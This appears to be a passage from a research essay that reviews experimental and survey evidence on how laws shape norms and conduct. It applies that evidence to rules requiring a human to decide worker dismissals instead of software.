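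Any publicised limit might have produced these jumps, so Lane and colleagues also tested limits with no legal force. In one story, the driver remembered a petition that called speeds up to 75 mph appropriate and higher speeds inappropriate. In seven of ten such tests, ratings showed no statistically significant jump at the non-legal limit. The main exception was one of the two drink-driving tests, in which a limit proposed by a panel of scientists had about as much effect as the legal one.

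### What a lawbreaker reveals

Lane and colleagues explain the jumps by what people infer about someone who breaks the law, building on Bénabou and Tirole's model of reputation. Suppose a shopkeeper earns £10 by selling alcohol to a teenager, and the amounts that shopkeepers would give up to avoid the harm this does are spread evenly between £0 and £20. If the sale is legal, those who would give up less than £10 sell, and their average is £5. If the sale is illegal and the expected cost of getting caught is £4, only those who would give up less than £6 still sell, and their average is £3. The sale does the same harm in both cases, but an observer has reason to think worse of the shopkeeper who breaks the law.

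To test this explanation, the researchers asked another 2,767 people how likely the characters were to keep a promise to a friend, return extra change to a cashier or volunteer for a charity. In the sex, alcohol and cash stories, people thought characters just over the legal limit were clearly less trustworthy and honest than those just under it. They also thought the characters over the limit were less likely to volunteer, but this difference was smaller.

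On this explanation, the norm depends partly on the penalty. If the expected cost of getting caught in the example falls from £4 to £1, the average concern of those who sell illegally is £4.50, only slightly below the £5 for legal sellers. If the expected cost falls to zero, the difference disappears. So part of what Lane and colleagues call the law's expressive power is an indirect effect of its sanctions, including the criminal record through which strangers learn of the offence. Under California's SB 947, the employer pays the $500 penalty, so on this account people would learn little about the character of a manager who ignores the act.

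The evidence doesn't settle how much enforcement matters. Lane and colleagues found only weak support for the model's prediction that the law has less effect on norms when people think the police tolerate violations. Some people may also follow a general norm of obeying the law, so even an unenforced rule could matter. But that norm alone would not explain why the law affected judgements of selling alcohol more than judgements of speeding.

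The researchers found better support for two other explanations of the weaker driving results. The law tended to have less effect on the judgements of people who thought that a violation could be accidental or that the police would find it hard to measure. This suggests that rules requiring "meaningful" human involvement may also have less effect, because no test can show whether a manager really considered a dismissal in the way a blood test can show how much a driver drank. Compliance would be easier to judge under a ban on decisions with no human involvement at all, though a firm could comply by adding a token review.

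### When the lawbreaker is a manager

Goerges, Lane and colleagues (2023), in *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?*, repeated the experiment with about 4,000 people in Texas and Florida to test whether the law affects judgements differently depending on the race or gender of the people involved. They found little sign that it does. Two of their new stories are about employers. In one, a manager hires a cleaner for a few cents more or less than the minimum wage. In the other, a manager consults the company's legal department and then offers an expectant parent slightly more or less unpaid leave than the law requires.

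On the same scale from +1 to −1, ratings in Texas fell by about 0.67 when the wage became illegal and by about 0.93 when the leave did. The falls for drink-driving and speeding were below 0.2. So people can think worse of a manager for breaking employment law even when the worker loses only a few cents an hour.

These stories are the closest the threshold studies come to the case of a manager who lets software dismiss someone. But the participants were members of the public, and a manager may care more about what other managers think. The minimum wage is also an old and familiar law, so an experiment on a new law would show more about how quickly such judgements form.

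SB 947 is well suited to such an experiment because it takes effect on a fixed date, 1 July 2027. Researchers could ask personnel managers to judge an employer who let software alone dismiss a worker, either on 30 June or on 1 July, and pay them for predicting other managers' answers. A large difference between the two dates would suggest that the dismissal's legality affects the answers. A small difference would be harder to interpret, since the publicity in 2026 might already have changed opinions about dismissals on both dates.

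### A law that arrived overnight

The threshold studies show how people judge an act only under laws that have existed for years. The best evidence of what happens when a law is new comes from the evening of 23 March 2020, when Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced Britain's first COVID-19 lockdown. A day earlier, he had said he wanted people to be able to enjoy parks and open spaces.

Galbiati, Henry and colleagues, in *How laws affect the perception of norms* (2021), used an online survey that had started three days before the announcement. It asked people what they thought about four measures against the virus and what they believed others in their country thought. The researchers compared the change in British answers with the change in other countries over the same days, drawing on more than 94,000 responses. The announcement raised perceived support by about

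- 14 percentage points for a general curfew,
- 13 points for closing shops,
- 7 points for avoiding social gatherings,
- 3 points for not shaking hands.

The results were similar when the researchers compared only 22 March with 24 March, which left little time for other events to change people's minds. They were also similar when the comparison included only countries that had not changed their own policies during the survey. When the researchers pooled lockdowns across all the countries, the effects were at most about half as large. Britain's lockdown was unusually sudden, so people may learn less from the introduction of a law they already expected.

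People's own views changed much less than their beliefs about others. Support for avoiding gatherings and handshakes did not change significantly, and support for a curfew and for closing shops rose slightly. Before the announcement, most people underestimated how much others supported the measures, and afterwards their estimates were closer to the truth. The exception was handshakes, where people's initial error was smallest and the announcement had the smallest effect.

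Galbiati and colleagues therefore think the law worked mainly by giving people information about one another. If it had worked by making the disapproved behaviour rarer and more shameful, they would have expected people's own views to change too. Weak enforcement also counts against this explanation. British police were told to favour discussion over punishment, and issued fewer than 16,000 fines in three months, compared with more than a million in France.

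But people also learned from the announcement that the government now considered the epidemic an emergency, and they might have concluded from this that others would be frightened enough to support a curfew. The same speech might have changed perceptions nearly as much if the prime minister had only recommended staying at home. The survey data also end on 30 March, so they cannot show how long the effect lasted.

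British respondents were unusually open to learning that others agreed with them. In the United States, wearing masks became a sign of political allegiance, and Nadler notes that some opponents reacted to mask mandates with defiance and even violence.

### News of a court ruling

A court's change to the law is less obviously a response to public opinion than a legislature's. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, studied the June 2015 ruling that legalised same-sex marriage throughout the United States. Before the ruling, they recruited more than 1,600 people for an experiment, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*. Some read an article predicting that the court would rule in favour of same-sex marriage, and others read that it would rule against. Those who expected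 a favourable ruling thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, and were more supportive themselves.

Tankard and Paluck then followed a separate group of 1,063 people through the real ruling, surveying them five times between March and late July. After the ruling, people thought other Americans were more supportive, but their own attitudes stayed the same. Because the whole country heard about the ruling at once, this part of the study had no comparison group. Lane and colleagues point out that studies of changes in the law may pick up the effects of other events, such as heavier media coverage. Their objection applies less to Tankard and Paluck's experiment, which assigned articles to people at random and found the same effect on perceived norms.

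Chen and Yeh (2025), in *Shaping societal norms*, also randomly assigned what people read. They hired data entry workers to transcribe news reports about American obscenity cases, in which judges decide how far the law may restrict sexual material. Some workers transcribed reports of progressive decisions and others transcribed reports of conservative ones. The progressive decisions made workers' own sexual attitudes more liberal and changed what they thought others approved of, but did not change how they said they behaved.

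This result supports the claim that legal news can shift a norm, but it also gives reason not to assume that conduct will follow. It may be weak evidence about offices, however. Sexual behaviour is private and depends on having a willing partner, so a few news reports might not change it much even if they completely changed the reader's views, whereas a manager can stop delegating dismissals to AI the next morning.

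The findings on personal attitudes are mixed. Attitudes changed in both experiments that used news of court decisions, but barely changed in the surveys before and after the lockdown and the marriage ruling. If participants in the experiments answered soon after reading the news, the studies may have measured an effect on their opinions that would have faded. Another possible reason is that people outside the laboratory had already heard the arguments many times. A change in perceived norms alone could still influence Carla, who follows a social norm, but not David, who follows a moral rule.

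### Averages that hide a backlash

Average attitudes can stay the same even if some people become more favourable and others more hostile. A study by the psychologist Eric Hehman and colleagues suggests that something like this happened with same-sex marriage, which 35 states had legalised by June 2015. Anti-gay bias fell more sharply in states that had passed legislation locally, according to the McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.* Inverse reported that bias had also been falling in the other 15 states, but rose there after the Supreme Court's decision.

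The fall in bias in the states that acted on their own is hard to interpret, because it may have led to the legislation. The rise in the other 15 states is less open to that objection, since the change there came from a federal decision. Hehman said that his data could not explain the backlash, but he thought people had probably seen the decision as a threat to their values. He also suspected that the increase had since levelled off or reversed.

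The backlash concerned personal attitudes, so it is compatible with Tankard and Paluck's finding on perceived norms. Someone can learn from a ruling that most Americans support same-sex marriage and, as a result, dislike same-sex marriage more. A manager who thinks politicians or unions have forced a human-decision rule on her industry could react the same way. She would correctly believe that the public disapproves of automated dismissals, but favor them more than she did before.

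### From citizens to firms

The argument for human-decision rules starts from the premise that people who could delegate a decision know of the rule and read it as disapproval. These studies provide almost no evidence on whether those people will know of it. The researchers put the legal limit into each story or paid people to type out the news, and the lockdown and the marriage ruling were almost impossible to miss. Unlike these participants, a restaurant owner may never have heard of SB 947.

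The studies' results are more encouraging when people know the law. Participants thought worse of the character of someone who broke it, and of managers who broke employment law by a narrow margin. But the results for driving were weak, which suggests that people don't treat every legal limit as a moral one. A manager who is required to have someone corroborate a dismissal might view skipping that step much as drivers view doing 71 mph on a motorway.

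The next premise is that this reading changes what people believe others do and approve of. The evidence on approval is good. The effect appears in studies with different designs and weaknesses, in more than one country, and is large enough to matter for at least some laws. There is less evidence on what people think others do, because most of the questions were about approval. This gap matters for a manager like Ben, who would keep making his own decisions only if he believed his rivals did too.

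Almost all the participants were ordinary citizens or students judging familiar acts, and most were thinking about the general public's opinions. Managers care more about one another's opinions than the public's, so the effect on them could be much smaller. It could be just as large if they discuss the law with one another, but the evidence from citizens cannot show which is true.

A firm's decision to automate also usually involves several people. A director buys the software, a technician sets it up and a manager stops reading the letters. Observers may find it harder to judge the character of any one of them than that of a shopkeeper who checks a teenager's age and sells him alcohol anyway. This would weaken the effect of a human-decision rule unless the rule makes a particular person responsible, as California's rule on medical necessity does.

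The effect could be stronger for automated dismissals because they are new. People have had decades to learn what others think of speeding, but managers may have little idea what their colleagues think of letting software fire someone. The lockdown changed perceptions most where people had misjudged one another, so a rule requiring a human decision could have a large effect if managers underestimate how many of their colleagues dislike automated dismissals. If few managers make that mistake, a law that reveals their colleagues' views will not help.

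## Evidence that unenforced or barely enforced laws change conduct

If a law requires managers to decide every dismissal themselves, a manager who is doing so a year later might have done so without the law. In *The Force of Law* (2015), Frederick Schauer argues that much apparent obedience is like this, because people mostly do what they want or think is right, and that often happens to be legal. When law does change their conduct, he thinks the reason is usually coercion. In a line Nadler quotes, he says people obey "because of what will happen to us if we do not".

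Most people wouldn't take a frail old man's wallet even if nobody could see them, and they probably wouldn't if theft were legal. To answer Schauer, researchers need to find people who change their behavior because of a law whose penalty is absent or too small to explain the change. Nadler objects that Schauer separates law from norms too sharply. If Turkish drivers wear seat belts because their friends approve, the friends may approve partly because of the debate that led to the seat-belt law. She also cites an estimate that differences in expected punishment explain only 5 percent of the variation in illegal drug use. But a law that fails to deter people may not influence them in any other way either.

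Some United Nations diplomats in New York obeyed parking rules that the city could not enforce against them, but most of the others complied only when it could punish them. Until 2002, immunity protected diplomats from the penalties for ignoring parking tickets. In a study by Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel (2007), which Nadler describes, diplomats from countries with very corrupt governments were the most likely to accumulate unpaid tickets. Many from less corrupt countries obeyed the rules anyway, probably out of habits they had formed at home. Late in 2002 the city gained the power to take away offenders' diplomatic licence plates, and unpaid tickets fell by about 98 percent.

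### Following a spinner

McAdams and Nadler tested whether an announcement with no authority can change behaviour. In their experiment, 95 students played about nine rounds of Hawk–Dove for real money, with a new opponent each round. Each player chose either to insist or to give way. A player whose opponent insisted earned nothing by giving way and lost $1 by insisting too.

Before each round, some groups watched the experimenter spin a spinner that pointed to one player insisting and the other giving way. In other groups, a student acting as leader wrote the suggestion on the blackboard. The experimenters told players in both kinds of group that they were free to ignore the suggestion. The table shows how often players made the suggested move and how often players in groups without a suggestion happened to make the same move.

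| Source of the suggestion | Players who made the suggested move |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Spinner | 65% |
| Student chosen at random | 74% |
| Student chosen for a high quiz score | 76% |

A spinner cannot punish anyone, and nobody thinks it has a right to give orders, but players followed it anyway. They thought insisting was fair only when the suggestion had called for it. But a player who expected her opponent to follow the spinner and insist saved a dollar by giving way, so giving way was not necessarily a sacrifice.

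In *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, McAdams and Nadler replaced the spinner with a legal rule. They asked 361 people to imagine a dispute with a stranger over a cat that each believed was theirs. Some participants learned that the cat legally belonged to the stranger, but that a lawsuit would cost too much and neither the police nor the courts would step in.

In one version, if both people insisted, the cat would go to a distant shelter, which might kill it. Learning about the law reduced the share who insisted from 44 to 27 percent. In another version, the cat would go to a responsible new owner far away, and the payoffs made insisting the better choice whatever the stranger did. There, learning about the law barely changed the share who insisted, from 66 to 64 percent.

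The difference between these two effects could have been due to chance. But a second experiment, in which 92 law students negotiated an imaginary contract, produced a similar and statistically significant difference. A legal default that the students were free to change reduced insistence from 72 to 42 percent when they needed to reach some agreement. When they preferred no contract to the other side's terms, insistence fell only from 90 to 78 percent, a drop that could have been due to chance.

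These results fit the coordination model, but they are discouraging for human-decision rules in industries where AI saves a lot of money. A firm that profits from automating dismissals regardless of what its rivals do is in the same position as the people who did better by insisting regardless of what the stranger did. The experiment also suggests that people with strong convictions may ignore an unenforced law, since participants who said they chose what they thought was deserved paid almost no attention to it, even when the cat might die. But they were only imagining the dispute, and people with a real cat at stake might have behaved differently.

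### A weak fine, with and without a vote

Tyran and Feld (2006), in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent*, studied the harder problem of getting people to give up money to benefit others. An earlier version, *Why People Obey the Law* (2002), describes the experiment in detail.

Students in groups of three each received 20 points, which they could keep or put into a common pot. Each point in the pot gave every member of the group half a point. A student who contributed all 20 points got only 10 back, so she was 10 points better off keeping everything, whatever the others did. But if all three contributed everything, each ended up with 30 points instead of 20. The students played only once and never learned who had done what, so they had no reputation to protect.

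In some versions, a rule required students to contribute all their points and fined those who didn't. The severe fine, 14 points, was larger than what a student could gain by keeping her points. With the weak fine, 4 points, she was still 6 points better off if she contributed nothing. Without a rule, students contributed 30 percent of their points on average. The table shows what they contributed in the other versions.

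| How the group got its rule | Weak fine | Severe fine |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenters imposed it | 38% | 93% |
| The group voted for it | 64% | 96% |
| The group voted against it | 22% | 15% |

When the experimenters imposed the weak fine, it had no statistically significant effect. This supports Schauer, since an imposed fine worked only when it was large enough to deter people. But when a group voted for the same weak fine, its members contributed far more.

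The result of the vote affected how much students contributed, whether they had supported or opposed the weak fine. Tyran and Feld had asked each student what she would do after every possible result. Students who voted for the fine contributed 62 percent if it passed and 17 percent if it failed, while those who voted against it contributed 68 and 23 percent. The higher contributions in groups that passed the fine therefore can't be explained only by generous people having voted for it.

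The vote changed what students expected of one another. They expected the other two members of their group to contribute about 25 percent if neither supported the rule and about 95 percent if both did. Students who expected more from others tended to contribute more, like Carla, the manager who follows a social norm.

Tyran and Feld thought their results supported the idea that laws can activate norms, but not that laws can easily create them, because a community is most likely to vote for a law that fits norms it already has. A group of three students is also very different from a state. California's managers did not vote on SB 947. At most they had voted for or against some of the legislators who passed it, and other managers can infer little from those votes about who intends to comply.

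### Asking for more

Perhaps people respond to what a rule demands of them, even if they had no say in it. Galbiati and Vertova (2007), in *Behavioural Effects of Obligations*, tested this with 108 students at the University of Siena, in groups of six. Each student had 20 tokens, and each token she contributed earned every member of her group, including her, 0.3 tokens. The experimenters announced a minimum contribution of 0, 4 or 16 tokens, but students could give less.

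A minimum is normally tied to a penalty, so raising it also changes the financial incentives. Galbiati and Vertova avoided this by also rewarding students who gave more than the minimum. Each student had a one in twelve chance of being checked, and if checked, she lost 1.2 tokens for each token below the minimum or gained 1.2 for each token above it. Giving one more token therefore improved her expected result from the check by 1.2/12, or 0.1 tokens, whatever the minimum was. She also got back 0.3 from the group, so each token she gave still cost her 0.6.

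| Stated minimum | Average contribution | What students expected others to give |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.30 | 9.44 |
| 4 | 9.36 | 8.69 |
| 16 | 15.05 | 14.67 |

Raising the minimum from 4 to 16 added nearly six tokens to the average contribution, although the higher minimum did not make giving more profitable. Raising it from 0 to 4 had no clear effect. Students gave about eight tokens when no minimum applied, so a minimum of 4 was below what they already gave.

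The students also reported how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the rest of the group. Even with others' contributions held constant, students who faced a higher minimum were willing to give more. Their answers averaged 7.81 tokens with a minimum of 0, 10.31 with a minimum of 4 and 12.62 with a minimum of 16. The stated duty therefore seems to have changed students' own willingness to contribute as well as their beliefs about others. But Galbiati and Vertova tried each minimum in only one session of 36 students, so other differences between the sessions could have affected the results.

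The effect may not last. In *Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public Good Games* (Galbiati and Vertova, 2008), people played repeatedly, and stated duties affected how quickly contributions fell but could not sustain cooperation on their own. An unexpected increase in the minimum contribution raised contributions only temporarily, and an unexpected cut did not alter the downward trend. A firm dismisses people year after year, so the repeated game is a better guide to its behaviour than a one-off game.

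### When Swiss cantons stopped requiring people to vote

Several Swiss cantons used to require their citizens to vote and charged those who didn't a token fine. (Schaffhausen still does, and the fine is six francs.) In *Is There An Expressive Function of Law?*, Funk (2007) followed turnout across cantons over time and found that it fell significantly on average when they abolished the duty. The size of the fall differed widely between cantons and was closely related to how many people had voted before.

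Funk found that introducing postal voting, which saved people a trip to the polling station, did not affect turnout. This makes less convincing a reply Schauer could make, that a fine of a few francs is still a fine. If citizens had been so sensitive to small burdens that a few francs could get them to the polls, saving them the trip should have persuaded more of them to vote.

However, postal voting also made it harder to see who had voted. In a later paper, *Social Incentives and Voter Turnout* (2010), Funk found that after its introduction, turnout fared worse in small communities, where neighbours could most easily notice who went to the polls. Some people may have voted partly to be seen voting. That would explain why making voting easier did not raise turnout overall, but it would also weaken the argument that small burdens hardly mattered.

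Funk measured what happened when cantons removed the duty to vote, so her study may not tell us what happens when a government creates a duty. Citizens who had voted under the duty for twenty years had a habit of voting and friends who voted too, and a new duty starts without these. Her finding is more directly relevant to repeal, and suggests that loosening a rule can change conduct even if almost nobody has ever faced a serious penalty for breaking it. That is a reason to watch what employers do under Britain's new data protection rules.

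### Hitting children

In 1979 Sweden became the first country to forbid parents from hitting their children. The ban carried no new penalty, although assault was already a crime. The government sent a brochure about the law to every household with children and publicised it on milk cartons. Within about two years, more than 90 percent of Swedes knew about the ban.

Swedish parents now hit their children much less than they did in the 1960s, but the 1979 ban on corporal punishment doesn't explain all of the decline. About half of Swedes thought corporal punishment was necessary in 1965, compared with about a third in 1971 and 11 percent in 1994. Parliament had also begun removing parents' legal permission to hit their children in 1957 and finished in 1966. The ban may have sped up the decline or only reflected a change already under way.

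For *Effects of Banning Corporal Punishment in Europe* (2011), Kai Bussmann and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 parents in each of five countries in 2007. Sweden, Austria and Germany had banned corporal punishment by then, while France and Spain had not. Swedish parents reported using it far less than parents in the other four countries, and French and Spanish parents generally reported using it more than Austrian and German parents did. These results are consistent with bans working, but here too the disapproval may have come before the law.

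The comparison between Austria and Sweden is more informative about the effect of publicity. Austria had banned corporal punishment in 1989 with a much smaller public campaign, and its parents still hit their children much more often than Swedish parents did. But Sweden's ban came ten years earlier and the country had a longer history of disapproving of corporal punishment, so publicity is probably only part of the explanation.

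All these figures also depend on what parents were willing to admit. If a ban makes hitting a child more shameful, parents may hit as often as before and lie about it. A survey asking managers whether they let software fire people would have the same problem, especially after the practice became illegal.

### Seat belts

In the United States, a primary seat-belt law lets police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. A secondary law lets them ticket her for it only after stopping her for something else, so it is much harder to enforce. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), estimated that secondary laws raised seat-belt use by about 11 percentage points and primary laws by about 22.

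Some of the 11 points under secondary laws could be an expressive effect, but drivers could still be ticketed under those laws, so some may have buckled up to avoid a ticket. The extra 11 points under primary laws are easier to explain by enforcement. Maggie Wittlin's *Buckling Under Pressure* (2011) used seat-belt laws to test the expressive theory directly, and its results also suggest that enforcement matters more than the law's message.

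This result is disappointing for the expressive theory because seat belts look like an easy case. Wearing one takes almost no effort and protects the wearer, the laws are well known, and anyone in the car can see who is complying. Perhaps most passengers don't care enough to say anything, and a visible breach creates social pressure only if the people who see it object.

### What the successful cases have in common

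The table compares the cases on three conditions that might explain why some rules changed conduct and others didn't. It leaves out publicity because in every case nearly everyone concerned knew the rule.

| Rule | Effect on conduct | Could people who cared see a breach? | Cost of complying | Did people have a say? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law on who owns the cat, where a clash was the worst outcome | Clear | Yes, the other claimant | None, if the other person insists | No |
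| Same law, where insisting always paid | Almost none | Yes, the other claimant | High | No |
| Weak fine imposed by experimenters | None that was clear | No | 6 of 20 points | No |
| Weak fine the group voted for | Large | No | 6 of 20 points | Yes |
| Stated minimum of 16 tokens | Large at first | No | 0.6 of each token | No |
| Swiss duty to vote | Turnout fell after repeal | Yes, in small communities | A trip to the polls | Often, through referendums |
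| Swedish ban on hitting children | Probable, but hard to separate from earlier trends | The child could | Little | Through parliament |
| American seat-belt laws | Mostly where police could enforce them | Yes | Almost none | Through state legislatures |

None of the conditions in the table guarantees success. The comparison between the two weak fines is the clearest, because only the vote differed. The cat dispute provides fairly good evidence that people are more likely to follow a law if doing so is in their interest once they expect others to follow it. The evidence that visibility helps is weaker. Postal voting suggests that it does, but some rules still influenced the anonymous players in the two games with common funds.

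Publicity may be closer to necessary, since people can hardly respond to a rule they have never heard of, but it is not sufficient. Everyone in Tyran and Feld's experiment knew about the weak fine, yet it had little effect until they voted for it.

### Automated decisions

A dismissed worker usually can't tell from her letter whether a manager or a program chose her. Californian workers will learn from SB 947's notice that a human reviewed the decision, but not how carefully. The manager's colleagues and the technicians who run the software are the most likely to notice a breach, but they may hesitate to object because the company pays them too.

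A weak penalty could make them even less likely to speak up. *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement* (2010) found in experiments that mild legal sanctions partly replaced participants' own efforts to punish bad behaviour. A technician might likewise decide that policing automated dismissals is now the Labor Commissioner's job. Overall, though, the mild sanctions achieved more compliance at a lower cost.

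Money is a bigger obstacle. If software saves a firm €400 per dismissal and the expected fine is €100, the firm still gains €300 by breaking the rule, three-quarters of the original saving. In Tyran and Feld's experiment, a weak fine left students with 60 percent of what they could gain by contributing nothing. Only 36 percent fully complied when the experimenters imposed the fine, compared with 58 percent when their group had voted for it. The students stood to gain only about $2.70 by not complying, while a company that dismisses 1,000 people a year would gain €300,000, and that sum will grow as the software gets cheaper.

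Complying with SB 947 may cost much less than that, since the act lets an employer rely primarily on software if any human corroborates the result. This makes compliance more likely but may also limit how much the act changes. Galbiati and Vertova's minimum of 4 tokens had no clear effect on what students gave, because most were already giving more. Similarly, a manager who already glances at the software's reasons before she signs may think SB 947 requires nothing more.

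Publicity is easier to improve. The news stories about "robo bosses" probably reached many personnel managers, but California could write to everyone affected, as Sweden did, for instance by enclosing a page about the rule with employers' payroll tax forms. If the page warned how many managers let software make layoff decisions without review, it could reassure managers who do the same. Nadler notes a similar risk in copyright law, where strict enforcement might backfire by showing people how many others break it.

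A trade association could also ask its members to vote on a code that requires a person to consider every dismissal and sets a small fine for breaking it. In Tyran and Feld's experiment, passing a rule by vote led even the students who had voted against it to contribute much more. The effect would probably be weaker among hundreds of companies with much larger sums at stake, and a code would not bind companies outside the association. But members would learn how many of their competitors had voted for it, which they cannot learn from a statute.

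## What is known about law and attitudes to machine decisions

Most Europeans dislike software dismissing workers, so a law against it would mostly repeat what they already think. It could still show managers how many others share that view, if they hear about the law. Some of the reasons for the dislike would disappear if the software improved.

### Which decisions people want humans to make

The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018). Participants objected to machines making such decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. Bigman and Gray linked the objection to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. Limiting the machine to advice or making it seem more expert showed some promise, but the objection was hard to eliminate. These studies predate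 chatbots that can discuss a moral dilemma at length, so people's beliefs about how fully machines can think may have changed.

In April and May 2024, Eurobarometer, the EU's opinion survey programme, interviewed 26,415 people in all 27 member states about AI and other digital technologies at work. *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) reports that 62 percent had a positive view of AI at work. The use that worried people most was employers dismissing workers automatically, which concerned 78 percent. Fewer were concerned about monitoring workers (63 percent), or about assessing their performance and selecting job applicants (57 percent each). Opinion was almost evenly divided on allocating tasks and shifts, and two-thirds welcomed the use of these technologies to improve safety.

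In the same survey, 74 percent thought it important to prohibit fully automated decisions at work, and 19 percent did not. The interviewers asked how important such a rule "would be", although Article 22 had already applied for six years. Many supporters of the rule may not have known that it largely existed already. Support was higher in Austria, at 85 percent, but the text of Article 22 alone cannot explain the difference because it applies in every member state.

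People's general opinions about machines may also be a poor guide to how they treat a particular recommendation. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite experiments in which people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. For example, a manager could tell an interviewer that software should never choose whom to dismiss, but still follow its ranking of employees when making dismissals.

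It is unclear whether people object less to machine decisions as they get used to AI. Eurobarometer found that younger people and people with jobs were more positive about uses of AI in the workplace, which could mean that familiarity reduces objections. But the share of Europeans who thought the latest digital technologies were good for society fell by 8 percentage points between 2017 and 2024, to 56 percent, while those technologies were spreading. Neither finding is about who should make a decision. Researchers would have to survey the same managers before and after their companies adopted the software to learn whether using it weakens their objections.

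### Human and robot judges

Experiments on courts give a better idea of why people object to machine decisions. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked Americans to read about John Smith, who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and always lost. Some participants read that a human had decided his case and others that an algorithm had, with both described as highly competent. The researchers also varied whether John got a hearing and whether anyone could work out how much each factor had counted in the decision. Participants then rated the procedure's fairness from 1 to 7.

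| Change to the procedure | Effect on fairness, first study (1,710 people, all three cases) | Effect on fairness, second study (5,086 people, bail only) |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| People can trace how the decision was reached | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second study, participants thought an algorithm that offered a hearing and a traceable decision was about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. But both features also made human judges seem fairer, so the gap remained when human and machine followed the same procedure. A government could close the gap only by giving people better treatment from the machine than they would have received from a person. That may be realistic for small claims, where a human hearing is expensive, but it is less so for sentencing, where defendants can usually address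 the judge already.

The size of the gap did not clearly depend on whether the case concerned a camera or a prison sentence. This seems to conflict with the European survey, in which people were much more worried about dismissals than about shift schedules. But John's cases were all formal disputes with a loser, and the two studies asked different questions. People may care about fair procedure whenever someone rules against them, and still worry most about rulings with serious consequences for them.

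Chen and colleagues also estimated how much of the gap in the second study came from particular beliefs. Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for 29 percent and doubts about its thoroughness for 27 percent. The belief that it would not understand John's perspective accounted for 12 percent, and the belief that he had less of a voice for only 2 percent. These estimates rest on the strong assumption that, apart from trust in legal authorities, which the researchers measured, nothing about the participants affected both their beliefs and their fairness ratings. If the estimates are roughly right, much of the public resembles Anna, the manager who refuses to use the software because she thinks it makes too many mistakes. Better software could then remove more than half of the objection, though perhaps slowly, since the participants doubted the algorithm even after reading that it was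 very accurate.

About 30 percent of the gap remains unexplained and could reflect the kind of objection that Bigman and Gray described. Accuracy figures would not persuade someone who thinks that only a being with feelings should send a man to prison. But if the estimates are right, the reason that most of the public finds convincing weakens as software improves.

People do not necessarily want machines excluded from decisions. *Fair governance with humans and machines*, an experiment on government decisions, found that participants rated fully automated decisions least fair and decisions that combined software's predictions with a high degree of human involvement most fair. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), 7,651 participants judged the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human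 who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Human review eliminated the overall gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions, even when the human gave the case minimal scrutiny. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals.

A rule requiring a person to sign off on machine decisions would satisfy many people's wish for a human decision-maker, but they might not press for anything more. If managers correctly believed that the public minds an unsigned decision far more than one signed carelessly, public disapproval would give them a reason to sign decisions but little reason to read them first.

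### Telling people what the law requires

Participants in these experiments on courts were not told whether the law allowed an algorithm to decide. The most direct test of whether the law affects moral judgements of a machine is *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine* (Huang, 2019). Huang gave 952 American adults a story about a driverless car controlled by software called Charlie. A tree falls into the road, and the car swerves towards two cyclists. If it continues, it will seriously injure both of them. If it swerves again, it will crash into a ditch and seriously injure its passenger, who owns the car.

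Participants read one of three statements about the law, chosen at random. In the first, a driverless car had to put its own passengers first; in the second, it had to minimise casualties without favouring its passengers; and in the third, the law did not address the subject. After learning that the car had crashed into a ditch, participants judged whether this choice was morally prohibited, permissible or required.

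| What participants read about the law | Morally prohibited | Morally permissible | Morally required |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car must protect its passengers | 16.4% | 53.1% | 30.6% |
| The car must minimise casualties | 9.1% | 45.9% | 45.0% |
| No law on the subject | 8.1% | 57.1% | 34.8% |

Changing the law from protecting passengers to minimising casualties raised the share who thought the crash was morally required by 14 percentage points and lowered the share who thought it was prohibited by 7 points. Both differences were too large to put down to chance. The 14-point rise means that at least about one person in seven answered differently because of the law. The true share would be higher if some people reacted against the law, offsetting others who followed it.

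Huang also expected a law that takes no position to move people towards the neutral answer, "permissible", and people did choose it most often when there was no law. He is cautious about this comparison because people may have read the absence of a law as a deliberate choice to allow anything. If this effect exists, Britain's new rules, which let companies automate most decisions with safeguards, might lead people to think that automation is neither good nor bad.

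These results suggest that law can affect judgements of machines as well as of shopkeepers and drivers, but Huang did not test a law that reserves decisions for humans. In all three versions the software controlled the car, and the law only affected what the software should do in an emergency. Huang also asked participants for their own moral judgement, not what they thought other people would say. In the studies of Britain's lockdown and the American marriage ruling, beliefs about others' views changed more than personal views did, so asking about other people's views might have produced a larger effect here too.

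The experiment could also overstate the law's effect on attitudes in everyday life. Participants had just read about the law and had to answer a question about it before continuing, which may have led some to guess what the researcher was looking for. Huang points out that the experiment could instead understate the effect, since people who had lived with driverless cars and their laws for years might have absorbed those laws more deeply. He also didn't tell participants about any penalty. In his earlier study of a human who could divert a runaway train, the law seemed to make more difference when participants read that the person would be liable.

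Huang also asked participants who bore some moral responsibility for the crash, and they could name more than one party. Of those who thought the crash was morally prohibited, 66 percent named the company that created the software, 43 percent the lawmakers, 32 percent the car's owner and 11 percent the software. Experiments with 5,904 people in *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021) similarly found that delegating work to AI tends to shift responsibility up the chain of command. A manager who lets software dismiss an employee may therefore expect people to blame her director or the software company. If so, she has less reason to worry about her own reputation, unless the law names her as the person who must decide.

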